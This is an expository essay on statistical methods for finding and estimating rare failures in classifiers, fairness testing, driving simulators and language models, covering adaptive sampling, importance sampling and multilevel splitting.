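The tester does not know R in advance, but can estimate it by dividing the number of new failures found so far by the total number of tests, including the uniform draws. The tester has to estimate the current yield from recent local tests, and a short run of misses is weak evidence that the yield is low. At a true yield of 6.4%, about 1 in 20 runs of 45 tests contains no failures, so a tester who leaves after ten misses will abandon many good regions. Repeats of known failures should count as misses, or the search will appear productive long after it has stopped finding new ones.

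The same rule gives a very different answer if the tester wants to find regions instead of failures. Once a seed has revealed a region, further tests inside it reveal no new regions, so the tester should leave at once. A few local tests may still be worthwhile to check whether a new seed belongs to a known region.

### How much is left to find?

As a tester samples for new regions, more of the draws land in regions already found, and at some point the tester has to decide whether to continue. That decision depends on the probability that the next uniform draw reveals an unseen region. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is f₁/n, where n is the number of draws so far and f₁ is the number of regions seen exactly once.

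The number of regions seen exactly once in n uniform draws, divided by n, estimates the chance that the next draw reveals an unseen region. Suppose a draw hits a given region with probability q. That region remains unseen after n draws with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that the next draw reveals an unseen region is on average the sum of q(1 − q)^n over all regions. The expected number of regions seen exactly once is the sum of nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n in each term.

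In the ten-region example, a tester who makes 100,000 uniform draws will on average see 3.3 of the small regions exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next draw finds a new region is 3.3/100,000, or 0.0033%. The true chance is also 0.0033% on average, because another 3.3 small regions remain unseen, each with probability 0.001%. The tester can expect to wait about 30,000 draws for the next new region. A single run gives a rougher estimate, because f₁, the number of regions seen exactly once, could easily be one or six.

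Böhme introduced the estimate to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a tester looking for new behaviour like an ecologist looking for new species. According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes how to project the estimate forward to a longer run. In the example, another 100,000 draws would lower the chance of finding a new region to about 0.0012% per draw.

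The estimate applies only to draws from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. If the tester adds the results of local tests, every region with a local search will have dozens of hits, f₁ will fall to zero, and the search will look complete when it isn't. The tester also has to decide which failures belong to the same region. Splitting one region into many by mistake raises f₁, and merging separate regions lowers it.

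When a run has found no errors, *STADS* also uses the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes one. An error would count as a new species, so it cannot be more likely than a new species of any kind. This only works if the tester also sorts the passing inputs into species, for example by the path they take through the program. If all passes count as one species, a run without failures gives an estimate of zero, and the rule of three is a better guide.

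### Tests that take longer

So far every test has counted the same, but directed tests often take longer than uniform ones. If a local test takes c times as long as a uniform one, its yield per unit of time is λ/c instead of λ. Ignoring the time spent finding seeds, local search finds failures faster as long as c is below the lift, λ/θ. In the example, this holds as long as a local test takes less than 200 times as long as a uniform one. With a lift of 2, the lowest that the Aequitas results imply for the random forest, local search loses its advantage once a local test takes twice as long.

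In 2014 Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, derived a limit of this kind for testers who want to cover the input space. They divide the space into parts in which either every input fails or every input passes. Their ideal systematic method tests exactly one input from each part. Random testing often hits the same part more than once, but it needs no analysis. The limit is how much longer a systematic test can take than a random test before random testing becomes more efficient.

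If the input space is divided into 100 equal parts and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one, random testing covers more of the space at first. In the time it takes to run 80 random tests, random testing covers 55% of the space and systematic testing covers 40%. Both reach 80% in the time it takes to run 160 random tests. After that, systematic testing covers more, because random tests keep landing in parts that have already been tested.

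Böhme and Paul prove that, for parts of any size and a coverage x of at least 63%, random testing reaches x sooner, on average, if a systematic test takes more than 1/(ex − ex²) times as long as a random one, where e is 2.718. For 90% coverage the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, random testing is faster on average when a systematic test takes more than 41. For 99% coverage the limit is about 37. These limits are for the program most favourable to the systematic method. If all parts have the same size, random testing reaches 90% coverage sooner even when a systematic test takes only 2.6 times as long.

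Random testing does much worse when the tester wants to find rare errors. Böhme and Paul give a second limit for a tester who has time for n random tests and wants to find as many errors as possible:

c ≤ (n/k) × 1/(1 − (1 − q)^n),

where k is the number of parts and q is the probability of the smallest part that fails. In their example, a program has a million paths, the rarest of which has a probability of one in 100 million. A random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester has an hour, enough for 360,000 tests. The limit is then about 100, so the systematic method can be worth using only if each test takes less than about a second. When n is much smaller than 1/q, the limit is close to 1/(kq), which rises as the smallest failing part gets rarer. A directed method may therefore spend more time on each test when the failures it looks for are rare, provided it really does avoid repeating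 itself.

No real method meets that condition. Böhme and Paul point out that a practical tool can only approximate the true parts, and that a better approximation usually takes more analysis. They also expect the analysis to take longer for larger programs, so beyond some program size, random testing is generally more efficient than such methods.

### Active search

Statisticians have studied a more general form of this problem, dividing a budget between exploring and exploiting. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) defines active search as finding as many members of one class as possible with a fixed number of queries. Here the class is the failures and each query is a test. A model gives every untested input a probability of failing, and the searcher updates the model after each result.

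For the last query, the best choice is the input most likely to fail, because no later query can use the result. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) calls this greedy rule "most-likely positive" and applies it to every query. An example from Garnett and colleagues shows that it can be a mistake for earlier queries. Two inputs are linked, so that either both fail or both pass, and they fail with probability 20%. A third input is independent of them and fails with probability 25%. (The percentages are illustrative.) With two queries, a searcher following the greedy rule tests the third input first and then one of the linked pair, and expects 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 failures. A searcher who looks ahead tests one of the pair first, then tests the other if the first fails or the third input if it passes. The expected number of failures is then 0.2 ×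 2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.60.

The two linked inputs form a small failure region, and testing it first helps because a search that finds one failure there can then find another. Garnett and colleagues prove that a search that looks further ahead can beat a more short-sighted one by any factor. Their proof uses different-sized groups of linked inputs. A search that looks only five steps ahead treats a group of five the same as a group of 5,000, so it chooses small groups that are slightly more likely to fail and misses the large ones.

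The value of looking ahead also depends on the remaining budget. Early on, it can be worth giving up an easy failure to look for a region with more of them. Near the end, too few tests remain to benefit from finding such a region, so the tester should test close to known failures. If the aim is to find many failures, most uniform draws should therefore come at the start of the search and most local tests at the end.

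Exact planning many steps ahead is impractical because the work grows as (2N)^ℓ for N inputs and ℓ steps. With 100,000 inputs, looking two steps ahead means considering about 40 billion combinations. Garnett and colleagues reduce this work by proving that, for some models, inputs below a certain probability can't be the best choice, so the program can skip them.

They treat estimating the share of a class as a separate task, which they call active surveying, where the searcher picks the query expected to most reduce uncertainty about the total. The two tasks can favour different inputs even with the same data and model.

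An active search that counts every failure equally stays in a rich region for as long as it lasts. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) makes each further find in the same class worth less than the one before. In the ten-region example, a tester might value each region at the logarithm of one plus the number of failures found there. The purely uniform plan then scores 9.7, and stopping at the first seed scores 9.9. The score is 25.7 with 100 local tests per seed, 28.5 with 1,000 (the even split), and 15.6 with 10,000. The even split scores highest among these plans, though a different value function would move the optimum.

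### A dial between exploring and exploiting

Nguyen and Nguyen used 15 sets of about 6,000 images each to test how to divide the budget. They wanted to find failure patterns, defined as connected groups of at least ten errors. In each round, their program chose 25 images for a person to label. A weight controlled the choice, ranging from pure exploitation (images likely to be misclassified) to pure exploration (images unlike those already labelled).

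With pure exploitation, the program labeled an average of 11% of the images before confirming a first pattern, compared with 36% for pure exploration and 33% for uniform sampling. After 20% of the images were labeled, exploitation had confirmed 33% of all patterns, an even mix 31%, and uniform sampling 6%. Two active learning methods, which choose the images that would most improve a classifier, did worse than uniform sampling.

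The best weight depended on whether most errors belonged to patterns or were isolated. When most belonged to patterns, the even mix confirmed 52% of the patterns, compared with 38% for pure exploitation. Exploitation did better when most errors were isolated, confirming 29% compared with 14% for the even mix. On one dataset, exploitation found errors well but patterns slowly, while the mixed versions had found every pattern by the time 40% of the images were labeled.

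The definition of success put uniform sampling at a disadvantage, because a pattern counted only once the program had labelled ten connected errors in it. A method that spreads its labels out will find errors in many patterns but reach ten in few of them. A uniform sample of 20% of the images has an 89% chance of including at least one image from any given ten-image pattern. If one example is enough for a developer to recognise the problem, uniform sampling is much better than these results suggest. The errors were also common, at 9% to 26% of the images, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare failures.

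### Tools that spread their tests

Some recent fairness tools divide the input space and split the testing effort among the parts. *MAFT* (2024) groups the original records into clusters and takes its starting records from each cluster in turn, so every cluster gets an equal share. BREAM (2023) gives more tests to clusters where failures are common. Jiang, Shen and colleagues presented it in *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models* for testers who can see only a model's decisions and have a limited number of queries.

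BREAM begins with 500 random inputs and trains a small neural network, the shadow model, to imitate the model under test. It then uses the shadow model's gradients to guide its search, and queries the real model only to check the results. Each time the number of labelled inputs doubles, BREAM divides them into more clusters, trains a separate shadow model for each, and gives each cluster search rounds in proportion to the share of failures found there. Clusters without failures still get a few rounds.

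The idea came from large random samples that Jiang and colleagues split into four clusters. In the census data, the share of inputs that discriminated by gender ranged from 0.5% to 4.5% between clusters, and by race from 0.3% to 9.4%. This coarse clustering would help only a little on its own. If the four clusters were the same size, 2.1% of random tests spread evenly across them would find a gender failure, and dividing the tests in proportion to each cluster's failure share would raise this to 3.2%.

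With 50,000 queries, BREAM found on average about ten times as many failures as Aequitas and 99% as many as ADF, which has access to the model's internals. For gender in the census data, BREAM found 17,357, Aequitas 1,362 and ADF 16,576. Most of the gain over Aequitas must come from the gradients, because a version of BREAM with a single shadow model and no clusters usually did only somewhat worse. For age in the credit data, that version did better than the full BREAM. Jiang and colleagues suspect that BREAM used up some clusters too soon there because there were too few failures.

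BREAM also limits the search around each seed to 200 local steps and leaves the seed early after 160 misses. This saves only 40 tests on a seed with no failing neighbours. A stricter limit would save more on models where seeds are easy to find.

In *Cobweb*, Guo, Zhao and Song (2025) object to local search around seeds because it covers too little of the input space. Their tool starts with inputs that are as far apart as possible, then favours new inputs that are close to discriminating and in areas with few inputs so far. On seven tabular datasets with fixed query budgets, they report average gains of about 1.6 times in effectiveness and 2.9 times in efficiency over earlier tools, and higher scores on three measures of diversity. Retraining on the failures Cobweb found reduced discrimination by 57% on average. This matters more to a developer than the diversity scores, since inputs can be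 far apart and still fail because of the same defect.

Spreading out the search also helped in *TESTNAV* (2026), which looks for combinations of image or data corruptions that badly harm a model while changing the input as little as possible. When there were many such combinations, a search that kept a varied set of candidates scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it found them all. A greedy local search that restarted whenever it got stuck scored 0.557, only slightly better than random order, which scored 0.510.

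## Can the failure rate still be estimated after a directed search?

Directed search finds many failures, but the share of its tests that fail is a poor guide to how common failures are, because that share depends mostly on where the search looked. On Fair SVM, 70.32% of the inputs from the fully-directed Aequitas search failed, about twenty times the share under uniform sampling. A regulator who took that figure for the failure rate θ would greatly overestimate how often the model fails.

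Even uniform draws give a biased estimate if the tester uses their results to decide when to stop. Suppose the failure rate θ is 1%, and the tester draws until the first failure, then estimates θ as one divided by the number of draws. The first failure takes 100 draws on average, but short runs give very high estimates, so the estimates average 4.65%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of uniform draws in advance and calculate θ from those alone. The tester can still search around any failure among them. This always works, but it ignores the local results, which make up most of the tests. Statisticians have found several ways to use them.

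### Exploring around each hit

Biologists who count animals from the air have the same problem. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive cluster sampling design with primary and secondary units*, mentions walrus surveys in which the aircraft follows a line chosen in advance but searches to either side whenever it meets a group. Averaging everything the crew saw would overstate the number of walruses, because the crew searched more widely where it found groups.

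Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive cluster sampling*, analysed designs of this kind and gave estimators that remove the bias. For a classifier, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a fixed number of inputs, n, uniformly at random.
2. Test the neighbours of every failure, then the neighbours of any new failure, until only passes surround the region.
3. Count the failures in each region found, M.
4. Calculate the chance that n uniform draws would hit a region of that size. In a domain of D inputs, it is 1 − (1 − M/D)^n.
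5. Divide each region's size by its chance of being hit, and add up the results.

The sum is an unbiased estimate of the number of failures. If a region contains M failures and the draws hit it with probability π, it adds M/π to the sum when hit and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds M.

Suppose a domain of 10,000 inputs has two failure regions, one of 40 inputs and one of 10, and the tester makes 200 uniform draws. The draws hit the large region with probability 0.551 and the small one with probability 0.181. The tester will get one of four estimates:

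| Regions hit | Probability | Estimated number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.7% | 0 |
| Small only | 8.2% | 55 |
| Large only | 45.2% | 73 |
| Both | 10.0% | 128 |

The estimate averages 50, which is the true number. Its standard deviation is about 42, compared with 50 for the ordinary estimate from the same 200 draws, so exploring helps a little, ignoring the extra tests it requires.

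Plain sampling would need 284 draws to match a standard deviation of 42, so exploring is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 84 extra tests. Exploring means testing every input in each region and all the passes around it. If the inputs have two attributes with 100 values each and the regions are blocks of 8 by 5 and 5 by 2, this takes about 40 extra tests on average. If they have four attributes with ten values each and the blocks are 5 by 4 by 2 by 1 and 5 by 2 by 1 by 1, it takes about 120, because a block has more neighbours when the inputs have more attributes. In that case, plain sampling is the better way to estimate the rate.

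The gain is small because the two effects of a region's size nearly cancel. A region twice as large has twice as many failures, but the draws are also about twice as likely to hit it, so the tester divides its failure count by a probability about twice as large. For small regions, π is close to nM/D, so M/π is close to D/n regardless of M. In the example, the region of ten counts as 55 failures, close to the 50 that a single failure counts as in the ordinary estimate.

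*Stratified adaptive cluster sampling* (Thompson, 1989) lists another estimator, which uses the expected number of draws that land in a region instead of the chance that at least one does. When every input either passes or fails, this estimator gives exactly the same answer as the ordinary estimate, so the extra tests do not improve it.

Exploring is much more useful when failures differ in importance. Suppose one of the region's 40 inputs represents 1,000 real customers and the other 39 represent none, and the tester wants to know how many customers the region affects. Plain sampling has a 2% chance of drawing that one input, and its estimate has a standard deviation of about 7,100 customers. Exploring the whole region after drawing any input in it cuts the standard deviation to about 900. Animal counts are similar because one plot may hold a single walrus and the next a hundred. Thompson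 reports that adaptive designs can be substantially more efficient for clustered populations.

The first draws need not be uniform either. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Forest Inventories* describes a survey that picks its first trees with probability proportional to the cross-sectional area of their trunks, then adds the trees within a fixed distance of any that have the rare feature. A bank could begin with draws from its operational distribution, as long as it uses the same distribution to calculate each region's chance of being hit.

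However, the tester has to know the full size of each region to calculate π, and a local search that stops after 1,000 steps leaves that size unknown. Nobody could explore every region to its edge for census classifiers with perhaps millions of discriminatory inputs, so the tester would have to go back to using only the uniform draws.

### DeepEST and the price of finding failures

When people have to label every image, a tester would like to use the same few hundred labels both to estimate θ and to retrain the classifier. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo developed DeepEST for this purpose in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). It picks images one at a time from a large unlabelled collection that represents the operational distribution. With probability 20% it picks uniformly, and otherwise it favours images with a warning sign, which may be low model confidence or network activity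 unlike that on the training images.

DeepEST sets the selection probabilities itself, so it can correct for them. If it picks an image with probability q and the image fails, it counts that failure as 1/q failures. Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, DeepEST has already found three failures, and it picks its next image with probability 1/500. If this image fails, the estimate is 3 + 500 = 503 failures, or about 5%. If it passes, the estimate is 3 failures, or 0.03%. Each step's estimate is very rough but unbiased, and the final estimate is the average of these estimates.

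One failure on an image with no warning sign can badly distort the estimate. DeepEST can reach such an image only through its uniform picks, so the image may have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being picked. If it fails, it raises the estimate from 200 labels by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for each failure under uniform sampling.

Guerriero and colleagues ran each method 30 times on five combinations of network and dataset, with 200 labels per run. The table compares uniform sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one guided by confidence alone and one by both confidence and distance from the training images. The last two columns show each version's mean squared error in estimating accuracy, divided by that of uniform sampling, so values below 1 mean a better estimate than uniform sampling gives.

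| Network and images | Failures in 10,000 | Found: uniform | Found: confidence | Found: combined | Error: confidence | Error: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, digits | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, digits | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
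| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

On all five networks, the confidence version found the most failures but gave worse estimates of the failure rate than uniform sampling. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, labelling about 28 uniformly sampled inputs would have given an equally precise estimate. The combined version found fewer failures, but its estimates were better than those from uniform sampling on three of the five networks, including both digit networks, where failures were rarest. The error ratios are rough because each figure is based on only 30 runs.

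Guerriero and colleagues summarize the gain as 5 to 30 times more failures than existing methods, which holds only for some pairs. The confidence version found 2.3 to 24 times as many failures as uniform sampling, while a version guided by another distance measure found practically no more on CN12.

DeepEST's selection formula depends on warning signs such as low confidence, not on whether earlier images failed. Its success therefore shows that low confidence often marks a failure. It is not evidence that the failures lie close together, although the method is also described as looking for clusters of them.

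*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared DeepEST with seven other methods on 11 networks, using between 50 and 800 labels. DeepEST was not among the three most precise methods in any of the 24 summary comparisons. A stratified method was among the top three in 22 of them. It divides the images into ten groups with similar warning signs, labels more images from groups that are large or varied, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's size.

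With 200 labels and low confidence as the warning sign, uniform sampling found an average of 14.6 failures across three networks that classify digits, the stratified method found 38.4, DeepEST found 80.5, and a simpler method, SUPS, found 69.8. SUPS picks each image with a probability proportional to one minus the model's confidence, then divides each result by that probability when estimating the failure rate. It had one of the three best trade-offs between failures found and precision of the estimate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. A tester who wants both failures and a precise estimate from the same labels therefore has little reason to use a more complicated method, provided low confidence is associated with failure.

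### Importance sampling and the region nobody found

SUPS is a form of importance sampling, which also works when there are too many inputs to list. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that favours likely failures. If an input is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as under the original distribution, its failure counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimate of θ is the sum of these weighted failures divided by the number of draws.

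A tester can estimate the failure rate by sampling around the failures a directed search has found, but the estimate also depends on what the search missed. Suppose a model has two failure regions, A and B, each covering 0.01% of the domain, so the failure rate θ is 0.02%. A local search has found A but not B. The tester marks out a zone around A that covers 0.1% of the domain and draws 1,000 inputs uniformly from it. A tenth of them fail. Each input in the zone was 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling of the whole domain, so the tester divides 10% by 1,000 and gets 0.01%. This is half the true rate because the zone doesn't include B.

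The estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.008% to 0.012%, and the true rate is far outside it. More draws from the same zone would narrow the interval around the wrong value. The tester can't detect the error from the results, because they would look the same if B did not exist.

Drawing some inputs from the whole domain removes the bias in theory, but the estimate from almost every run is still wrong by a factor of two or more. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 draws are uniform over the domain and 90% still come from the zone. The draws now have about a 1% chance of hitting B. If they do, that failure has a weight of 10 and adds one percentage point to the estimate, raising it to about 50 times the true rate. In the other 99% of runs, the estimate is still close to 0.01%, about half the true rate.

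A separate uniform sample can put an upper limit on the rate of failures the tester missed. If 3,000 draws outside the zone produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the failure rate there. This limit is ten times the estimate for A, so it is valid but not very helpful.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, deal with the missing region by proving that none remains. Their method assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, or a mixture of several, and that the model is a random forest or a network with ReLU neurons or similar parts. It looks for "dominating points", which are the most probable failures in different directions from the average input:

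1. Find the most probable failure in the whole input space.
2. Draw a plane through it that separates the average input from everything beyond that failure.
3. Remove everything beyond the plane, and find the most probable failure in what is left.
4. Repeat until no failures are left.
5. Draw test inputs from an equal mix of normal distributions, one centred on each point found, and weight the failures accordingly.

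A model with a single input shows why the search has to find every point. Suppose the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model fails above 4 and below −4. Plain sampling finds a failure about once in 15,800 draws. If the tester instead draws from a normal distribution centred on 4, half the draws fail, but practically none reach −4, so the tester will report half the true rate. If a draw did land at −4, its weight would be about 26 billion. The procedure of Bai and colleagues finds 4, removes everything above it, finds −4, and stops because no failures remain. Drawing half the inputs around each point then gives a good estimate without extreme weights.

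Bai and colleagues prove that their method stays efficient as failures become rarer. In one test, on a forest with three trees and two inputs, they compared it with reweighted uniform draws over a square. As failures became rarer, the relative error grew from about 5 to 40 for the uniform method and from about 2.5 to 5 for theirs. At the rarest setting, the uniform method would need about 64 times as many draws for the same precision.

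To prove that no region remains, an optimization program must solve a problem with many yes-or-no variables for each point. The problem grows in proportion to the size of the network or forest, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. The guarantee is therefore most realistic for small models, as with the exact methods for counting failures. A local search that stops finding new regions does not guarantee that none remain.

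### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Multilevel splitting, a method from the early 1950s, can start without a known failure, but it needs a score that shows how close each input is to failing. If a failure is a wrong label, the score could be the model's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the right class, so that a score of zero or more means failure.

The method computes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of all inputs score above a first level, a tenth of those score above a second level, and so on, then inputs above the sixth level make up 0.1^6 of the total, or one in a million. A tester can easily measure each tenth, but would struggle to measure the one-in-a-million fraction directly.

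Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and score them.
2. Set the first level so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that takes it below the level. This turns the copies back into a varied sample of the inputs above the level.
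5. Set the next level in the same way and repeat. When at least a tenth of the inputs are failures, set the last level at zero.
6. Multiply the shares of inputs that reached each level.

The fourth step resembles the local searches in fairness testing, but its purpose is to spread the inputs over everything above the current level in the right proportions. If it doesn't, the next share will be wrong.

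Those steps also account for nearly all the computation. With these settings, each level takes about ten million runs of the model. The table compares this with plain sampling, assuming that the random steps mix the inputs perfectly.

| Failure rate θ | Typical error of splitting | Model runs for splitting | Plain draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7% | 60 million | 185 million |
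| 1 in a billion | 9% | 90 million | 123 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 10% | 120 million | 93 trillion |

Splitting needs about a third as many runs as uniform sampling when the failure rate is one in a million, and about 1,400 times fewer when it is one in a billion. Using fewer steps can sometimes reduce the work further. On a small network with six inputs, Webb and colleagues found that varying the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference when they kept a tenth of the inputs at each level. When they kept larger shares, the estimates became biased, especially for the rarest failures.

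That network predicts whether two cars will collide. Webb and colleagues tested it on 500 requirements. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of these could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. For violations common enough to measure by plain sampling, the two methods gave similar rates.

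Larger networks needed more steps or more time. On small colour images, which have about four times as many input values as handwritten digits, the random steps took longer to spread the inputs. Webb and colleagues also tested a network with about two million parameters, using only 300 inputs at a time. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling where they could check.

If a model cannot fail, splitting would run forever, because the levels keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a failure rate of zero. Like a uniform sample that finds no failures, this result does not prove that the model cannot fail.

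Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews these methods for industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a single test may be a long physical simulation. Splitting has low variance in theory, but its many random steps can dramatically increase the number of tests. Engineers therefore often train a fast approximation, called a surrogate, and estimate the surrogate's failure rate instead. With enough data, this estimate approaches the true failure rate, but certification bodies want a guarantee that holds for the data available. Bousquet would prefer an upper limit that is above the true rate but less than ten times as large. He considers computing such a limit from a surrogate a tough open problem.

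### Failures without a warning

Splitting can go wrong in the same way as importance sampling if the score does not rise before a failure. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. Half the failures lie at the top of a gradual slope in the score, and the other half form a small island surrounded by inputs with low scores. Splitting discards the inputs around the island at the first level. The first 10,000 draws have a 0.5% chance of hitting the island, and if they miss it, the later steps will almost certainly follow the slope. The estimate is then one in two million, half the true rate.

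Repeating the run does not reveal the mistake, because nearly all the runs miss the island and so agree with each other. Webb and colleagues ran each estimate 30 times and reported barely visible error bars. This shows the method is consistent, but the comparisons with plain sampling and the exact results are much better evidence that it is right.

If all the failures are on islands, splitting will usually estimate the failure rate as zero. It would have this problem with a classifier that fails only when a text contains one exact password, if a nearly correct password has no effect on the score. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures in very small parts of the input space, and consider it unsuitable when an adversary is looking for the single nearest failure.

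Decision trees and forests cause a milder problem. Their scores change in jumps, so thousands of inputs can have the same score, and a level may not separate the best tenth from the rest. The proof that splitting is unbiased assumes continuous scores and perfect sampling at each level.

### A driving system with a useful score

There is usually some warning before a road accident, because the gap between two cars shrinks before they collide. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used this to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in a simulator. Each simulation lasted up to ten seconds and put the car on a highway with five others. The weather, starting positions and behaviour of the other drivers varied at random. Each simulation's score was its shortest time to collision, and a score below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure.

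About one simulation in 10,000 failed, which Norden and colleagues convert to one failure per 1,250 miles. They checked splitting against roughly 160,000 plain simulations. At one failure in 10,000, these would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value could easily be wrong by a quarter.

For failures this rare, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain simulations. Plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000, so a tester who expects a failure rate of 1% has no reason to use splitting.

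Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found, and used it for importance sampling. For the most dangerous events, importance sampling produced about 1,000 times as many failures as plain sampling, and it cut the variance of the estimates by a factor of about 100. In both comparisons, plain sampling used as many simulations as splitting and importance sampling combined.

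The failures fell into four visible groups, which combined direct sun or rain with low or high differences in speed. In some crashes, the sun blinded the camera and the system correctly reported high uncertainty about the next car's position, but the planning software used that uncertainty poorly and accelerated. The generative model learned only from failures that splitting had already found, so both stages could have missed a fifth group. Norden and colleagues note that the kinds of failure found by splitting depend on the number of samples and on how well the random steps mix.

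The rate also applies to the simulator rather than to real roads. The simulated car had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and a radar might have prevented some of the crashes. Reweighting also cannot correct the rate if the simulated traffic is unrealistic.

### Rare outputs of language models

In testing, a language model can give a thousand safe answers in a row and then a harmful one. But it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can often see a harmful answer becoming more likely before the model gives it.

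Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such information can replace enormous samples. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top output for random inputs from a stated distribution. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates, then chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was given the equivalent of 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce on average 0.7 hits for the most common of these tokens and 0.00007 for the rarest.

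Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the target token more likely and then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. Two others fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extend it to the extreme values that would produce the target, without searching for a failing input. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

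Extending a distribution may still be worth developing, because importance sampling depends on finding the inputs that cause the failure. Extending a distribution needs no examples of the failure, so it might detect some risk even when no search can find those inputs, as with the exact password. But it assumes that extreme values follow the same pattern as ordinary ones, and a hidden trigger could easily break that assumption.

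Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study a different kind of rarity. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then receive billions from users. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it never did so in testing. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

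The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the extremes. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−12 of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−8. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 12 to 8. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−5.3, or one in 200,000, and the worst of a million about 10^−2.4, or one in 230.

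Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Counting harmful answers is much less useful, because the test may contain none. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If users discover a way of asking that the test did not include, the worst query could be far more dangerous than forecast.
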